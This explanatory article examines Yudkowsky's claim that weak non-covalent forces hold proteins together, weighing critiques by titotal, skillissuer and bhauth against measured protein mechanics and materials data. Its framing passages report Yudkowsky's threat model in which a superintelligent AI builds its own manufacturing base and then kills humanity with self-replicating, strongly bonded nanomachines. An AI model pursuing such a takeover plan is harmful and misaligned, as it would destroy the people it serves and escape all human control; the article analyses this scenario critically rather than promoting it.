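# Yudkowsky's claim that weak forces hold proteins together, and the objections of Jacob Cannell and chemists

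## What Yudkowsky claimed and how the argument runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since 2008 that living things are much weaker than physics allows. He says that proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and that weak attractions called van der Waals forces hold them together when strong covalent bonds might have done so instead. In his view, a machine the size of a bacterium with strong bonds throughout could far outperform any cell. Yudkowsky first made the argument in an essay about lying, and later used it to explain how a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might kill everyone. In 2023, a physicist who writes as titotal objected to the chemistry, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, argued that cells already work close to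 the limit set by thermodynamics.

Chemistry matters to the AI argument because an AI would need a way to replace the people who power and repair its computers. In a comment under titotal's *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* (2023), Yudkowsky explains that it would make no sense for an AI to kill those people before it had its own manufacturing base. An engineered pandemic would not provide one, but microscopic machines that copy themselves might. Algae show that such machines are possible, since an alga is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that makes more of itself. How much an AI could improve on algae depends on how far they fall short of what physics permits.

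### Bonds and protein structure

Chemists measure the strength of a bond by the energy it takes to break it, usually in kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), where a mole is about 6 × 10²³ bonds. titotal gives these typical values:

| Bond | How it arises | Energy (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent | Two atoms share electrons | hundreds |
| Ionic | One atom gives an electron to another, and the opposite charges attract | 170 to 1,500 |
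| Hydrogen | Spare electrons on one atom attract a hydrogen atom that belongs to another | about 10 |
| Van der Waals | Shifting charges on neighbouring atoms or molecules attract each other | 0.4 to 4 |

Breaking the covalent bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kJ/mol, some 35 times as much as breaking a hydrogen bond and roughly 90 to 900 times as much as breaking a van der Waals contact. The energy of random heat motion at body temperature is about 2.6 kJ/mol. A single van der Waals contact therefore breaks and re-forms all the time, while a carbon–carbon bond almost never breaks by itself. The ionic figures describe salts and similar solids, but the attraction between two charged parts of a protein in water is far weaker.

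Scientists use "van der Waals forces" to mean different things. Solid-state physicists tend to reserve the term for attractions between fluctuating charges. Chemists often include attractions between molecules with permanent positive and negative ends, and some authors also include hydrogen bonds. Two people can therefore agree on all the physical facts about a protein and still disagree about whether van der Waals forces hold it together.

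The hydrophobic effect also matters, though it is not strictly a bond. Water molecules next to an oily surface can arrange themselves in fewer ways than those elsewhere. When oily parts of a molecule cluster, they expose less surface and free some of that water, so they tend to stay clustered.

A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids, small molecules of ten to twenty-five atoms, into a chain. The ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell, reads a genetic instruction and adds the amino acids one at a time from a set of about twenty kinds. Covalent bonds link each amino acid to the next, forming the protein's backbone. The order of the amino acids is the protein's primary structure.

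The chain then folds. Hydrogen bonds between stretches of the backbone produce spirals and flat sheets, called the secondary structure. These pack together into the three-dimensional shape, or tertiary structure, on which the protein's function depends. Much of the packing comes from interactions between the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. These interactions include hydrogen bonds, ionic attraction, van der Waals contacts and the hydrophobic effect. Some proteins also have disulfide bonds between side chains, which are covalent links between sulfur atoms. Several folded chains may also join into one working unit, such as insulin, which has two chains, or hemoglobin, which has four.

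According to a molecular biology textbook from Macmillan, weak interactions largely determine protein structures, mainly van der Waals forces, hydrophobic interactions and hydrogen bonds. Yudkowsky's emphasis on weak forces is thus close to the standard account of folding, though his choice to single out van der Waals forces is less so.

The strong alternative Yudkowsky usually has in mind is diamondoid. Chemists use this word for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the simplest of which is adamantane. Yudkowsky follows advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who use it more loosely for any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of covalent bonds, such as diamond. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular-scale machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed making them by mechanosynthesis, which means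 mechanically placing atoms or small molecules where they should bond.

### Versions of the claim from 2008 to 2025

The earliest version of the claim, in *Dark Side Epistemology*, is not about AI. Yudkowsky argues there that anyone who defends one falsehood soon has to defend many others, and he uses creationism as his example. To make a plausible case that someone designed human beings, a creationist would have to lie about the retina, the architecture of the brain and the proteins, which he says are held together by "weak van der Waals forces" where strong covalent bonds might have been used. He treats this weakness as a design flaw of the kind evolution leaves behind. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Dark Side Epistemology*, part of a series that revisited Yudkowsky's early essays, dates the piece to 17 October 2008.

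By September 2021 Yudkowsky was using the point in an argument about technology. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) records a chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a participant asked whether nanosystems were just a hypothetical superpower or something Yudkowsky expected an AI to achieve. Yudkowsky answered that the case for them was even stronger than the case for superintelligence, because Drexler's calculations set a "known lower bound" on what they could do. They would include devices the size of bacteria with much more power per unit of volume. Yudkowsky offered the protein claim as a shortcut to this result, saying that a reader of *Engines of Creation* could have guessed it before *Nanosystems* existed because the forces that hold proteins together are "much weaker than covalent bonds".

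The shortcut seems to be Yudkowsky's own, since titotal checked *Engines of Creation* and found nothing in it about van der Waals forces or covalent bonds. Drexler praises proteins' versatility in the book, treats custom-made proteins as the first step towards nanotechnology, and notes only that biological materials are less durable than metal or diamond.

Several later versions survive as quotations in titotal's post. In one comment, Yudkowsky contrasted human technology, which uses covalent and metallic bonds, with biology, which he said "sticks to ionic bonds" and to proteins that depend on van der Waals attraction. This is the least accurate wording of all, and Yudkowsky withdrew it in December 2023 because of lignin, the heavily cross-linked covalent polymer that stiffens wood. In a post on X, he described algae as self-replicating factories that run on ribosomes, even though van der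 Waals forces hold their proteins together, "which is why algae are far less tough than diamond". He argued that a superintelligence should therefore find it fairly easy to repurpose ribosomes and build "better, more strongly bonded, more energy-dense tiny things" that could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky made the claim to a general audience in the question session after a TED talk in 2023. This time he described the alternative to life as we know it as "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", whose parts "go down much sharper potential energy gradients". A sharper gradient means the parts release more energy when they come together and need more energy to pull apart. He said that ordinary proteins, by contrast, fold up and stay folded through "static cling".

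Yudkowsky had been calling the hypothetical weapon "diamondoid bacteria" since 2021. When titotal published a critical review of diamondoid research in the autumn of 2023, Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. The new phrase avoids that problem but doesn't distinguish the weapon from ordinary bacteria, which are also full of covalent bonds.

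The fullest restatement is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. It words the claim more carefully, saying that a molecular version of static cling does most of the work of holding a protein together while it folds. A note acknowledges that the backbone is covalent and that disulfide bonds strengthen hair and fingernails. The main text treats bone, wood and keratin as special cases that evolution managed to patch in.

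But Yudkowsky and Soares make a wider claim, that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". Bond energies are directly relevant to strength, but they don't show how much energy a cell wastes. The comparisons in the supplement don't show this either, because they concern the cargo and speed of aircraft and birds, the switching speed of transistors and neurons, and the storage of oxygen. One of the supplement's notes even describes the rotary motors inside cells as "incredibly thermodynamically efficient".

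### The argument in four steps

Put together, these versions make an argument with four steps:

1. Weak forces hold folded proteins together.
2. The weakest link sets the strength of the whole, so the strong bonds elsewhere in a protein do not help.
3. Machines with strong bonds throughout are physically possible and would far outperform cells.
4. Evolution could not reach such machines, but an intelligent designer could.

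Yudkowsky made the second step explicit only in December 2023, in his reply to titotal. He argued that steel beams joined with adhesive tape are only as strong as the tape, unless some clever arrangement of the parts gives a mechanical advantage. On this reading, the covalent backbone doesn't matter because it is not what breaks when flesh tears.

Steps 1 and 2 give a reason why flesh is soft, but they do not establish step 3, which Yudkowsky bases on design calculations. Besides Drexler's work, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* relies on Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell. The cell is a pressure vessel one micron across, made from a single crystal of diamond or corundum (aluminium oxide). Freitas calculated that it would withstand 100,000 atmospheres. At only 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as the same volume of natural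 red cells. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design may not work. They use it to estimate how far biology is from the limit.

If such machines are possible, one would like to know why billions of years of evolution have not produced them, and step 4 is the answer. Part of it concerns speed. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* in a population of *N* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread to every member, and has only about a 2*s* chance of doing so. With a 3 percent advantage and 100,000 organisms, that gives 768 generations and a 6 percent chance. (For a population of a million the supplement gives 2,763 generations, but the formula yields about 921. The larger number belongs to a 1 percent advantage.)

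This part of the answer is persuasive for giraffes and humans, but much less so for microbes. Algae often double in ten to twenty hours, so by the same formula, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage would spread in a few years even in a population of 10¹⁵ cells.

For single cells, then, the argument rests mainly on its other part, which concerns the routes open to evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful when it appears. If a new structure needs five genes at once, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the freely rotating wheel as evidence, because a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. They count only three times that life evolved the pair, all at the scale of molecules.

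In this account, weak bonds make it easier for proteins to evolve. Because weak forces fold a protein, a random mutation often produces a slightly different shape that still works, which gives selection something to improve. Tight bonds would make useful variants rarer. Proteins are weak, on this view, because evolution could do little with anything stronger, but a designer who can change many parts at once doesn't have that restriction. Such a designer could use the ribosomes in cells to make proteins that build tools from stronger materials, then use those tools to build better ones.

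Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could do this without a long period of experiment. They add that the book's main argument would hold even without nanotechnology.

### The critics

Most of the published criticism of the chemistry comes from titotal, a physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale for a living and disclaims any expertise in biology. An organic chemist with the pseudonym skillissuer sent titotal a fact-check, which broadly agreed with titotal's post but corrected some of its chemistry, and titotal added it to the text. A commenter with a chemistry degree also sided with titotal. A computational protein engineer was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky and wrote that "static cling" is factually wrong but a good analogy for how proteins behave.

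These critics focus on the first three steps, especially the words "held together". Cannell objects to the energy half of the third step, and his objection would apply even if Yudkowsky were right about every bond.

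## What holds a protein together

A protein's chain can snap, which requires breaking covalent bonds. The chain can also stay whole but unfold or separate from a neighbouring chain, which in most proteins requires breaking only weaker bonds. Much of the argument in December 2023 was about which of these kinds of failure Yudkowsky's phrase "held together" refers to.

### titotal's case and the replies

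titotal started with the chain. In a diagram of a short stretch of backbone, every bond is covalent. In a diagram of a beta sheet, the flat structure that forms when stretches of backbone line up side by side, titotal's rough count came to about 90 percent covalent bonds and 10 percent hydrogen bonds. In tertiary structure the mix varies from protein to protein, and disulfide bonds sometimes pin the folds covalently. titotal cited a source on the proteins associated with keratin, the material of hair and horn. In some of them, cystine, a pair of amino acids joined by a disulfide bond, makes up as much as 41 percent of the structure.

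titotal concluded that it is false to say van der Waals forces hold proteins together "rather than covalent bonds", even for someone who counts hydrogen bonds as van der Waals forces. The trouble lies in "rather than", or "instead of" in other versions, because it implies that covalent bonds do no holding, or too little to matter. Yudkowsky's 2021 wording only compares the strength of the two. titotal called that one defensible and would not have written the post if it had been the only version.

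In the original post, titotal summed up proteins as held together primarily by covalent bonds and secondarily by hydrogen bonds. After criticism, titotal called this summary muddled and revised the post to describe each level of structure separately.

Yudkowsky replied with his weakest-link argument about steel beams and tape. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended him at more length. Habryka thought it so obvious that covalent bonds join the atoms within a protein that he had not imagined anyone could read Yudkowsky as denying it. What "held together" means, he argued, depends on the level of organisation. Covalent bonds hold a single protein together, while non-covalent forces hold different proteins to each other, and both statements are true. On his reading, Yudkowsky was talking about tertiary structure and the attachment between proteins, where covalent bonds are the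 exception. (Habryka's example of an exception was lignin, which is not a protein. Keratin would have been a better one.)

titotal answered that none of the quoted versions mentioned tertiary structure, and that a listener who knew no biology would conclude that living things do not use covalent bonds. One commenter, who claimed no scientific training, had understood Yudkowsky in just that way.

titotal also argued that the chain deserves some credit for the fold. Heat can break a protein's weak bonds, yet the chain often folds back into the same shape as it cools. Without the covalent bonds there would be nothing left to refold. This is a good reason not to call the chain irrelevant, but it doesn't defeat Habryka's reading, since an unfolded enzyme does not work and the backbone alone cannot keep it folded.

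As a replacement, titotal suggested saying that proteins are long chains "pinned in place by a variety of forces, some of which are weak", whereas Drexler's machines could be dense crystals with only covalent bonds. Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write a version that worked for a general audience, and thought a more complicated picture added nothing to an explanation of how people would die. But titotal's version is only two sentences long, and Yudkowsky's own explanation at TED was hardly shorter.

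### The forces that keep a protein folded

The organic chemist skillissuer disagreed in part with both Yudkowsky and titotal. In water, skillissuer wrote, proteins keep their shape mostly through hydrogen bonds and hydrophobic interactions. Yudkowsky was right that mostly non-covalent forces hold some proteins together, but he named the wrong ones. skillissuer also rejected titotal's percentages, because a count of bonds doesn't show how strong each one is or which of them would have to break. Proteins that bear loads, such as collagen and keratin, have continuous covalent strands along their entire length.

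The computational protein engineer who liked "static cling" as an analogy would have picked hydrophobicity if limited to a single force. The engineer thought Yudkowsky was imagining a protein-like molecule that depended on covalent bonds for its shape and function, and expected such a molecule to work over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more solvents. Yudkowsky asked what everyday experience would convey hydrophobicity better than static cling, since nobody experiences oil collecting on water as a force that binds things.

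Researchers measure how much each force contributes by changing one amino acid in a protein, so that it loses a particular oily group or hydrogen bond, and testing how much less stable the fold becomes. Pace, Scholtz and Grimsley (2014), in *Forces stabilizing proteins*, reviewed 138 changes to oily groups in 11 proteins. Burying one CH₂ group, a basic unit of oily side chains, added about 4.6 kJ/mol of stability on average. In 151 changes to hydrogen bonds in 15 proteins, each bond also added about 4.6 kJ/mol on average, though the amount varied more. Deller, Kong and Rupp (2016), in *Protein stability*, cite earlier work by Pace's group that attributes about 60 percent of the stabilisation to the hydrophobic effect and 40 percent to hydrogen bonds.

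Pace and colleagues count van der Waals forces as part of the hydrophobic contribution, which they divide into two parts. One comes from removing oily side chains from water. The other, which they consider more important, comes from London dispersion forces, which are van der Waals forces in the physicists' narrow sense. These become stronger when atoms pack tightly inside the protein. If dispersion supplies more than half of that 60 percent, van der Waals forces provide over 30 percent of the total, not far below the share of hydrogen bonds.

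In some proteins, van der Waals forces may even dominate. *Dispersion interactions govern the strong thermal stability of a protein* (2007) describes an experiment in which changing a single phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid, in a protein's core made the protein much less resistant to heat. Calculations suggested that dispersion, a type of van der Waals force, was the main source of the protein's stability. Yudkowsky's choice of van der Waals forces was therefore better than his critics acknowledged, although it leaves out hydrogen bonds.

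Water weakens several of these attractions. According to *Life in Phases*, a review of how proteins behave in solution, a hydrogen bond has a strength of 25 to 40 kJ/mol in a vacuum but 8 to 10 in water. The attraction between two oppositely charged groups falls from as much as 100 kJ/mol to between 5 and 10.

But a folded chain can move in far fewer ways than a loose one, which cancels most of the gain from folding. Deller and colleagues estimate that a small protein of about 90 amino acids is only some 42 kJ/mol more stable folded than unfolded, roughly an eighth of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond. By this measure a protein's fold is flimsy. But the figure is the difference in energy between the two states, and it does not determine how hard one must pull to unfold the protein.

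### From bond energy to force

By the typical values given earlier, about 35 hydrogen bonds have the same energy as one carbon–carbon bond. skillissuer made a similar calculation for the synthetic fibre Kevlar, on another forum where titotal had shared the post. Each repeating unit of a Kevlar strand forms four hydrogen bonds with its neighbours. Using 17 to 38 kJ/mol per hydrogen bond and 473 kJ/mol for a covalent bond, skillissuer found that four to seven units would hold a strand in place more firmly than a covalent bond. A strand that shares at least about 30 hydrogen bonds with its neighbours will snap before it can be pulled out of the fibre. skillissuer argued that the same applies to beta sheets and collagen.

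Adding up energies this way makes sense only if the bonds have to break together. Two strips of Velcro are hard to slide apart lengthwise because all the hooks share the load, but easy to peel from one end because only a few hooks bear the load at any moment.

*Mesoscopic model for mechanical characterization of biological protein materials* (2008) describes the difference with a standard formula for the rate at which a bond breaks under a force *f*:

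*k*(*f*) = *k*₀ exp(*f*/*f*c), where *f*c = *k*B*T*/*x*

Here *k*₀ is the rate without any load, *k*B*T* is the energy scale of heat motion, and *x* is how far the bond stretches before it breaks. If *N* bonds share a pull *F* equally, each bears *F*/*N*, and together they can withstand nearly *N* times as much force as one bond. If they lie in a line along the pull, each bears all of *F*, and extra bonds add no strength.

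Titin, a giant protein that makes muscle elastic, is an example of how steeply the rate rises with force. Researchers often test one of its folded sections, I27, by pulling its ends apart with an atomic force microscope. *Protein folding mechanism revealed by single-molecule force spectroscopy experiments* lists two measurements of the force that unfolds it, 168 and 196 piconewtons (pN, trillionths of a newton). For the second measurement, *x* was 0.25 nanometres and *k*₀ was 0.00033 per second. If the whole section is treated as a single bond, the formula gives one unfolding about every 50 minutes without a load and about 50 per second at 196 pN.

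I27 holds out this long because its beta strands lie side by side, so the pull loads all the hydrogen bonds between them at once. *Transforming a fragile protein helix into an ultrastable scaffold*, a 2026 paper, explains that the hydrogen bonds in an alpha helix, the spiral form of the backbone, break one after another at only tens of piconewtons. Two helices wound around each other unzip at just 8 to 15 pN when pulled apart from the same end, and *Molecular mechanics of coiled coils loaded in the shear geometry* cites experiments in which making them longer did not raise the force. This weakness can be useful, because some helical proteins unfold under slight tension and expose new binding sites, which lets a cell respond to being pulled, according to *Force-induced remodelling of proteins and their complexes*.

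Non-covalent bonds can also be strong. Schoeler, Malinowska and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrastable cellulosome-adhesion complex tightens under load*, pulled apart two proteins that anchor a bacterium from the stomachs of cattle to plant fibres. The pair came apart at 600 to 750 pN. An antibody and its target bind with about the same affinity, but they separate at about 60 pN. In simulations, pulling pressed the two proteins from the bacterium into closer contact.

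In 2025 a team led by Peng Zheng at Nanjing University used AI to design proteins inspired by titin, with longer beta strands and 33 backbone hydrogen bonds instead of four. Chemistry World reported that the best design, SuperMyo, was more than four times as strong as the natural protein. A gel made from it kept its mechanical properties after an hour at 150°C. *Exploration Editors’ Favorite Research in 2025* gives unfolding forces above 1,000 pN for these designs. That is roughly 30 pN per hydrogen bond, against about 50 in titin, so the extra bonds made the protein much stronger but did not share the load perfectly.

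Other designed proteins also tolerate heat without a dense covalent network. *Mesostructured Water Enhances Stability of ProteinMPNN-Designed Ubiquitin-Fold Proteins* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-designed versions of ubiquitin, a small natural protein, that remain stable above 120°C. *Transforming a fragile protein helix into an ultrastable scaffold* (2026) reports variants that melt above 100°C. Adding metal-binding sites to one of them cut its spontaneous unfolding rate from 0.44 to 0.05 per second. Proteins can therefore be much tougher than most natural ones while still relying on weak forces to fold. This is evidence that the type of bond doesn't explain all their fragility, but it supports Yudkowsky's broader view that evolution left room for improvement.

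These forces can be set beside those that break covalent bonds, using mostly figures from Schoeler and colleagues:

| What gives way | Approximate force (pN) |
|---|---|
| Two coiled helices, unzipped from one end | 8–15 |
| An antibody and its target | 60 |
| A folded section of titin | 200 |
| The bacterial anchor | 600–750 |
| The strongest designed proteins | over 1,000 |
| A covalent gold–sulfur bond | 1,200 |
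| A covalent bond in a protein's backbone | over 2,500 |

The values depend on how fast the experimenter pulls, so small differences mean little, but they are good enough to test Yudkowsky's statement that forces "a hundred times as weak" as diamond's bonds determine the mechanical strength of proteins. Measured by energy, he is about right for a single van der Waals contact, since two methyl groups attract each other with about 3 kJ/mol, against 350 for a carbon–carbon bond. But a carbon–carbon bond is only 35 times as strong as a hydrogen bond. Measured by force, titin unfolds at about a twelfth of the force that breaks its backbone, and the bacterial anchor fails at over a quarter. Only structures that unzip fail at a hundredth of the backbone's breaking force or less.

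Titin stays in one piece even when it unfolds. *The Power of Touch* describes experiments in which a steady pull of about 130 pN broke the hydrogen bonds in each section, which then lengthened by 11 to 15 nanometres. A disulfide bond that the experimenters had added stayed intact. *Power Law Rheology of Folded Protein Hydrogels* (2022) examines a gel of covalently linked I27 sections. Strain first overcomes the weak forces that keep the sections folded, and the researchers expect that the gel finally fractures because covalent bonds break.

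### Which wordings hold up

Yudkowsky's versions of the claim fare very differently against this evidence:

| Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Van der Waals forces "much weaker than covalent bonds" hold proteins together (2021) | Defensible, but omits hydrogen bonds |
| Van der Waals forces do so "instead of" or "rather than" covalent bonds (2008 and later) | False of a whole protein; roughly true of most folds if the term covers all non-covalent forces |
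| Biology "sticks to ionic bonds" and proteins held by van der Waals forces | False, and withdrawn by Yudkowsky |
| "Covalently bonded" biology or bacteria as the alternative to life (2023) | Misleading; titotal accepts "strictly covalently bonded" |
| Forces "a hundred times as weak" determine proteins' strength (2023) | About right for the energy of one contact; roughly ten times too large for the force that unfolds titin |
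| Something like static cling "mostly" holds proteins together as they fold (2025) | Right about the fold, loose about the mechanism |

titotal's larger worry was about who would keep listening. Errors like these act as a "gullibility filter", titotal argued: people who know chemistry, or who look the claim up, dismiss everything else Yudkowsky says, while people who accept anything that sounds scientific stay. Habryka replied that dozens of people he knew, many with a deep understanding of chemistry, would use the same phrase or a similar one, and that commenters with doctoral-level training had understood the point.

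titotal conceded that it was an overstatement to say anybody with a background in chemistry or biology would react this way, but maintained that many experts would. The commenters were also a poor sample, in titotal's view, because Yudkowsky's admirers were overrepresented among them. Even there, the commenter with a chemistry degree thought that Yudkowsky had most likely misunderstood chemical bonding in biology altogether, so the wording had cost him some credibility with at least one reader of the kind titotal had in mind.

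## Whether stronger bonds would give better machines that can be built

Titin unfolds at about a twelfth of the force that would snap its backbone, which fits Yudkowsky's weakest-link argument about steel beams and tape. In the same reply to titotal, Yudkowsky extended the comparison to materials in which covalent bonds do carry the load. He thought the large molecules in lignin are joined by such bonds only at scattered points along their edges, like 10-centimetre-thick steel beams joined by 1-centimetre welds, which make a structure only as strong as the welds.

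Yudkowsky conceded that bone is an exception. Its mineral, hydroxyapatite, is an ionic crystal whose bonds he considered individually as strong as those in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mainly to irregularity, fault lines and poor resistance to local deformation. Strong bonds therefore don't guarantee a strong material, and bond energies alone are not enough to show that a machine would be strong.

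### Cracks, size and strength

Energy is not even the right quantity for a single bond, according to *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), a post by a LessWrong author who writes as bhauth. What resists a pull is force, which is the slope of the energy as the bond stretches:

*F* = d*E*/d*x*

Breaking one carbon–carbon bond takes about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If the bond gives way over 0.1 nanometres, the average force is 5,800 piconewtons. The same energy spread over 0.2 nanometres gives half that force.

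Even the force per bond is a poor guide to the strength of a piece of material large enough to handle, because cracks start at flaws and spread. bhauth cited tests on diamond films 6 millimetres wide and 0.25 millimetres thick, which failed at 230 to 410 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre). Carbon fibre is stronger, cheaper and more reliable. Weight for weight, the films are weaker than good timber, which withstands around 100 MPa along the grain and has less than a fifth of diamond's density.

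Engineers who need high strength usually embed strong fibres in a softer material that spreads the load between them. Wood has the same design, with cellulose fibres in a matrix that contains lignin. The load passes from fibre to fibre partly through non-covalent bonds, whose strength adds up along the fibres as it does in Kevlar. Yudkowsky's weakest-link argument made an exception for clever arrangements of this kind. bhauth pointed out that spider silk can be stronger than steel by volume, and that the structural fibres of wood can be stronger than steel by mass. bhauth later wrote that the strongest silk is somewhat weaker than Kevlar for its density but stretches much further, and that it can be spun from a solution in water, whereas Kevlar needs pure sulphuric acid.

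Toughness, or resistance to cracking, is a separate property, and ordinary diamond has little of it. When a commenter pointed this out, Yudkowsky admitted he had not expected that a sharp blow might break a diamond rod before a bone one. Another commenter looked up the figures. Bone has a toughness of 2 to 4 MPa√m, rising as high as 20 in places because tiny fractures deflect a growing crack. A natural single crystal of diamond has a toughness of about 2, but nanotwinned diamond, a synthetic form made of fine mirrored layers, reaches 26.6. Carbonado, a natural diamond made of small crystals at random angles, is also thought to be much tougher than a single crystal. Irregularity, which Yudkowsky blamed for the weakness of bone, can therefore make a material tougher.

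None of these bulk figures settles how strong a machine the size of a bacterium would be. The standard relation between strength σ, toughness *K* and the depth *a* of the worst crack is roughly:

σ = *K*/√(π*a*)

With a toughness of 2, bhauth's films would need cracks about 8 to 24 microns deep to fail at the stresses they did. A machine one micron across is too small to contain such a crack. If its worst flaw were 10 nanometres deep, the same formula gives a strength of about 11,000 MPa. In bending tests, diamond needles about 300 nanometres thick have withstood tensile stresses of around 90,000 MPa, more than 200 times the strength of the best of bhauth's films. The small scale of Yudkowsky's machines therefore helps his case on this point, and bhauth's figures don't apply to them because the films are large enough to contain much deeper cracks.

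However, nature can use small dimensions too. A physicist who commented on Yudkowsky's reply imagined the strongest material nanotechnology might produce, made of interlocking pieces of diamond separated by double sheets of graphene to stop cracks. The physicist expected it to be stronger than bone, tooth and spider silk, but by less than a factor of ten. That is far below the ratio of strength between a covalent bond and a van der Waals contact, because silk is already nearly as strong as its own covalent bonds allow. The figure is an informed guess, without a published calculation to support it. It compares the best engineered material with the best biological ones, and flesh is far softer than any of them. According to the physicist, flesh evolved mainly for metabolism, flexibility and easy growth, and animals use hide, gristle or chitin where they need something harder to bite through.

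One commenter under bhauth's post asked why an AI that wanted its own economy would need such strong materials. Diamond stalks could hold solar collectors above the trees, but machines that had already consumed the forest could lie flat on the ground. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that micron-sized machines with strong bonds could tear open cell membranes and white blood cells. But bacteria already make protein toxins that punch holes in membranes, so an attacker doesn't need diamond for that. Heat resistance is a better argument for strong bonds.

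### What weak bonds are good for

In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal asked whether anyone would want a protein with only covalent bonds. An enzyme holds its target molecules with weak bonds, shifts its shape around them, helps them react and releases the product. A tool that grips by covalent bonds must break those bonds every time it lets go, which titotal compared to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue.

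The organic chemist skillissuer qualified this by pointing out that some small organic catalysts have only covalent bonds and do the same job as an enzyme without changing shape much. At a minimum, a catalyst must fit the transition state, the brief arrangement of atoms in the middle of a reaction. Stiffness can even make it more active, as long as no stiff part keeps the reacting molecules out. However, these catalysts are generally less active than enzymes, and chemists have fewer ways to design them. Another commenter, in a debate with bhauth about nanomachines, suggested joining rigid pieces with single covalent bonds, which can rotate like pivots. Such a machine could change shape without weak bonds.

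Proteins have a stronger advantage in repair. Reactive forms of oxygen constantly damage proteins, and cells respond by continually breaking proteins down and reusing the amino acids. A reaction with water easily splits the links between amino acids, so the cell never has to go back to single atoms. skillissuer estimated that adding an amino acid to a new chain takes 4.2 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or about 290 kJ/mol. For comparison, titotal cited a figure from the mechanosynthesis literature of about 5 electronvolts (480 kJ/mol) to place one pair of carbon atoms on diamond. An amino acid contains ten to twenty-five atoms, so placing carbon would take roughly 8 to 20 times as much energy per atom. The estimate is crude because it leaves out the energy needed to make the amino acids and prepare the diamond surface.

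A protein with dense covalent cross-links would also be hard to recycle. Enzymes that digest proteins usually unfold a chain and cut it up piece by piece, which they cannot do with a mesh. Glucose already causes this problem in the body by slowly reacting with proteins and permanently linking their side chains, and the products accumulate with age.

Weak bonds also let a chain fold itself. The ribosome only has to add amino acids in the right order, and the chain reaches its shape as contacts form and the wrong ones break. A wrong covalent link would tend to stay. Yudkowsky treats weak folding as something evolution needed because evolution works by small changes, but a designer would also value self-assembly and easy repair. Without them, some other machine has to put every part in place and replace it when it breaks. But one of Yudkowsky's defenders wrote that some bonds in a cell may be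 weak merely because they are hard to reinforce with the materials a ribosome can handle, and the designed proteins that survive above 100°C suggest that he is right about at least some of them.

### Diamond enzymes and freely rotating wheels

Yudkowsky thought that animals lack diamond bones, despite diamond's strength, because of the way evolution searches. He saw little reason to think that enzymes for making diamond would be physically difficult, and suggested that they might need only three things to go right at once. Even then, the first speck of diamond would probably appear somewhere useless. Stronger bone would also bring little benefit if muscle tore first.

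bhauth disputed each part of this. Stronger bone would be useful even to an animal whose muscles fail first, because the skeleton could be lighter. Evolution has managed harder things than three simultaneous mutations. And no small set of mutations would be enough, because the obstacle is chemical. Calcium phosphate, from which bone mineral forms, dissolves in water as ions that proteins can carry to where they are needed. Diamond grows only from highly reactive intermediates, and making those takes extreme conditions that a cell could not contain.

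The commenter EGI liked the post but doubted this last claim. Enzymes form bonds between carbon atoms all the time, for instance when they make fatty acids. An enzyme might therefore build diamond by repeatedly replacing a hydrogen atom on the surface with a carbon atom.

bhauth replied that enzymes make such bonds with the help of reactive groups of atoms nearby, which stabilise the intermediate stages. Many of the reactions also move a hydrogen atom and form a temporary double bond. In diamond, each interior carbon atom has four carbon neighbours. An atom that already has three, all locked into the crystal, has no bond left over with which to form a double bond when the fourth arrives. The reaction has to go through a radical, a fragment with an unpaired electron, or something just as energetic.

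EGI admitted overlooking the problem of the fourth carbon and now thought diamond would be very hard to make with enzymes. The crystal also blocks more than half the space around the growing site, which leaves little room for the enzyme. EGI still saw a few possible routes, such as stripping a surface carbon of electrons so that another molecule would attack it. Some natural enzymes, the cytochrome P450s, are strong enough oxidisers to make that conceivable. Nobody in the exchange proved that a diamond enzyme is impossible, but the burden of proof has shifted to Yudkowsky, since there is a good chemical explanation for why bones aren't made of diamond.

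An intelligent designer who began with ribosomes and proteins, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would face the same difficulty, because changing many genes at once does not make a radical stable in water. EGI thought this did not severely limit biotechnology, because most uses don't need diamond and engineers could make it by ordinary industrial methods for those that do. Those methods would be adequate for a company but less useful to an AI trying to build a microscopic factory independent of human industry.

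Wheels were Yudkowsky's other evidence that evolution misses good designs. Of the three freely rotating wheels he counted, two are ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel, and the motor that turns a bacterium's flagellum, or tail. bhauth answered with a longer list of molecular machines that rotate:

- helicases, which unwind DNA
- RNA polymerase, which copies genes
- Rho factor, which ends the copying in bacteria
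- TrwB, which moves DNA across membranes
- the RecA family of proteins, which repair DNA

ATP synthase and its relatives also come in several types, and many flagellar motors can run in reverse. According to bhauth, rotation is otherwise rare because a part that moves back and forth is usually smaller and easier to evolve. Large animals lack wheels for different reasons, including that a blood vessel cannot keep turning to feed a rotating part.

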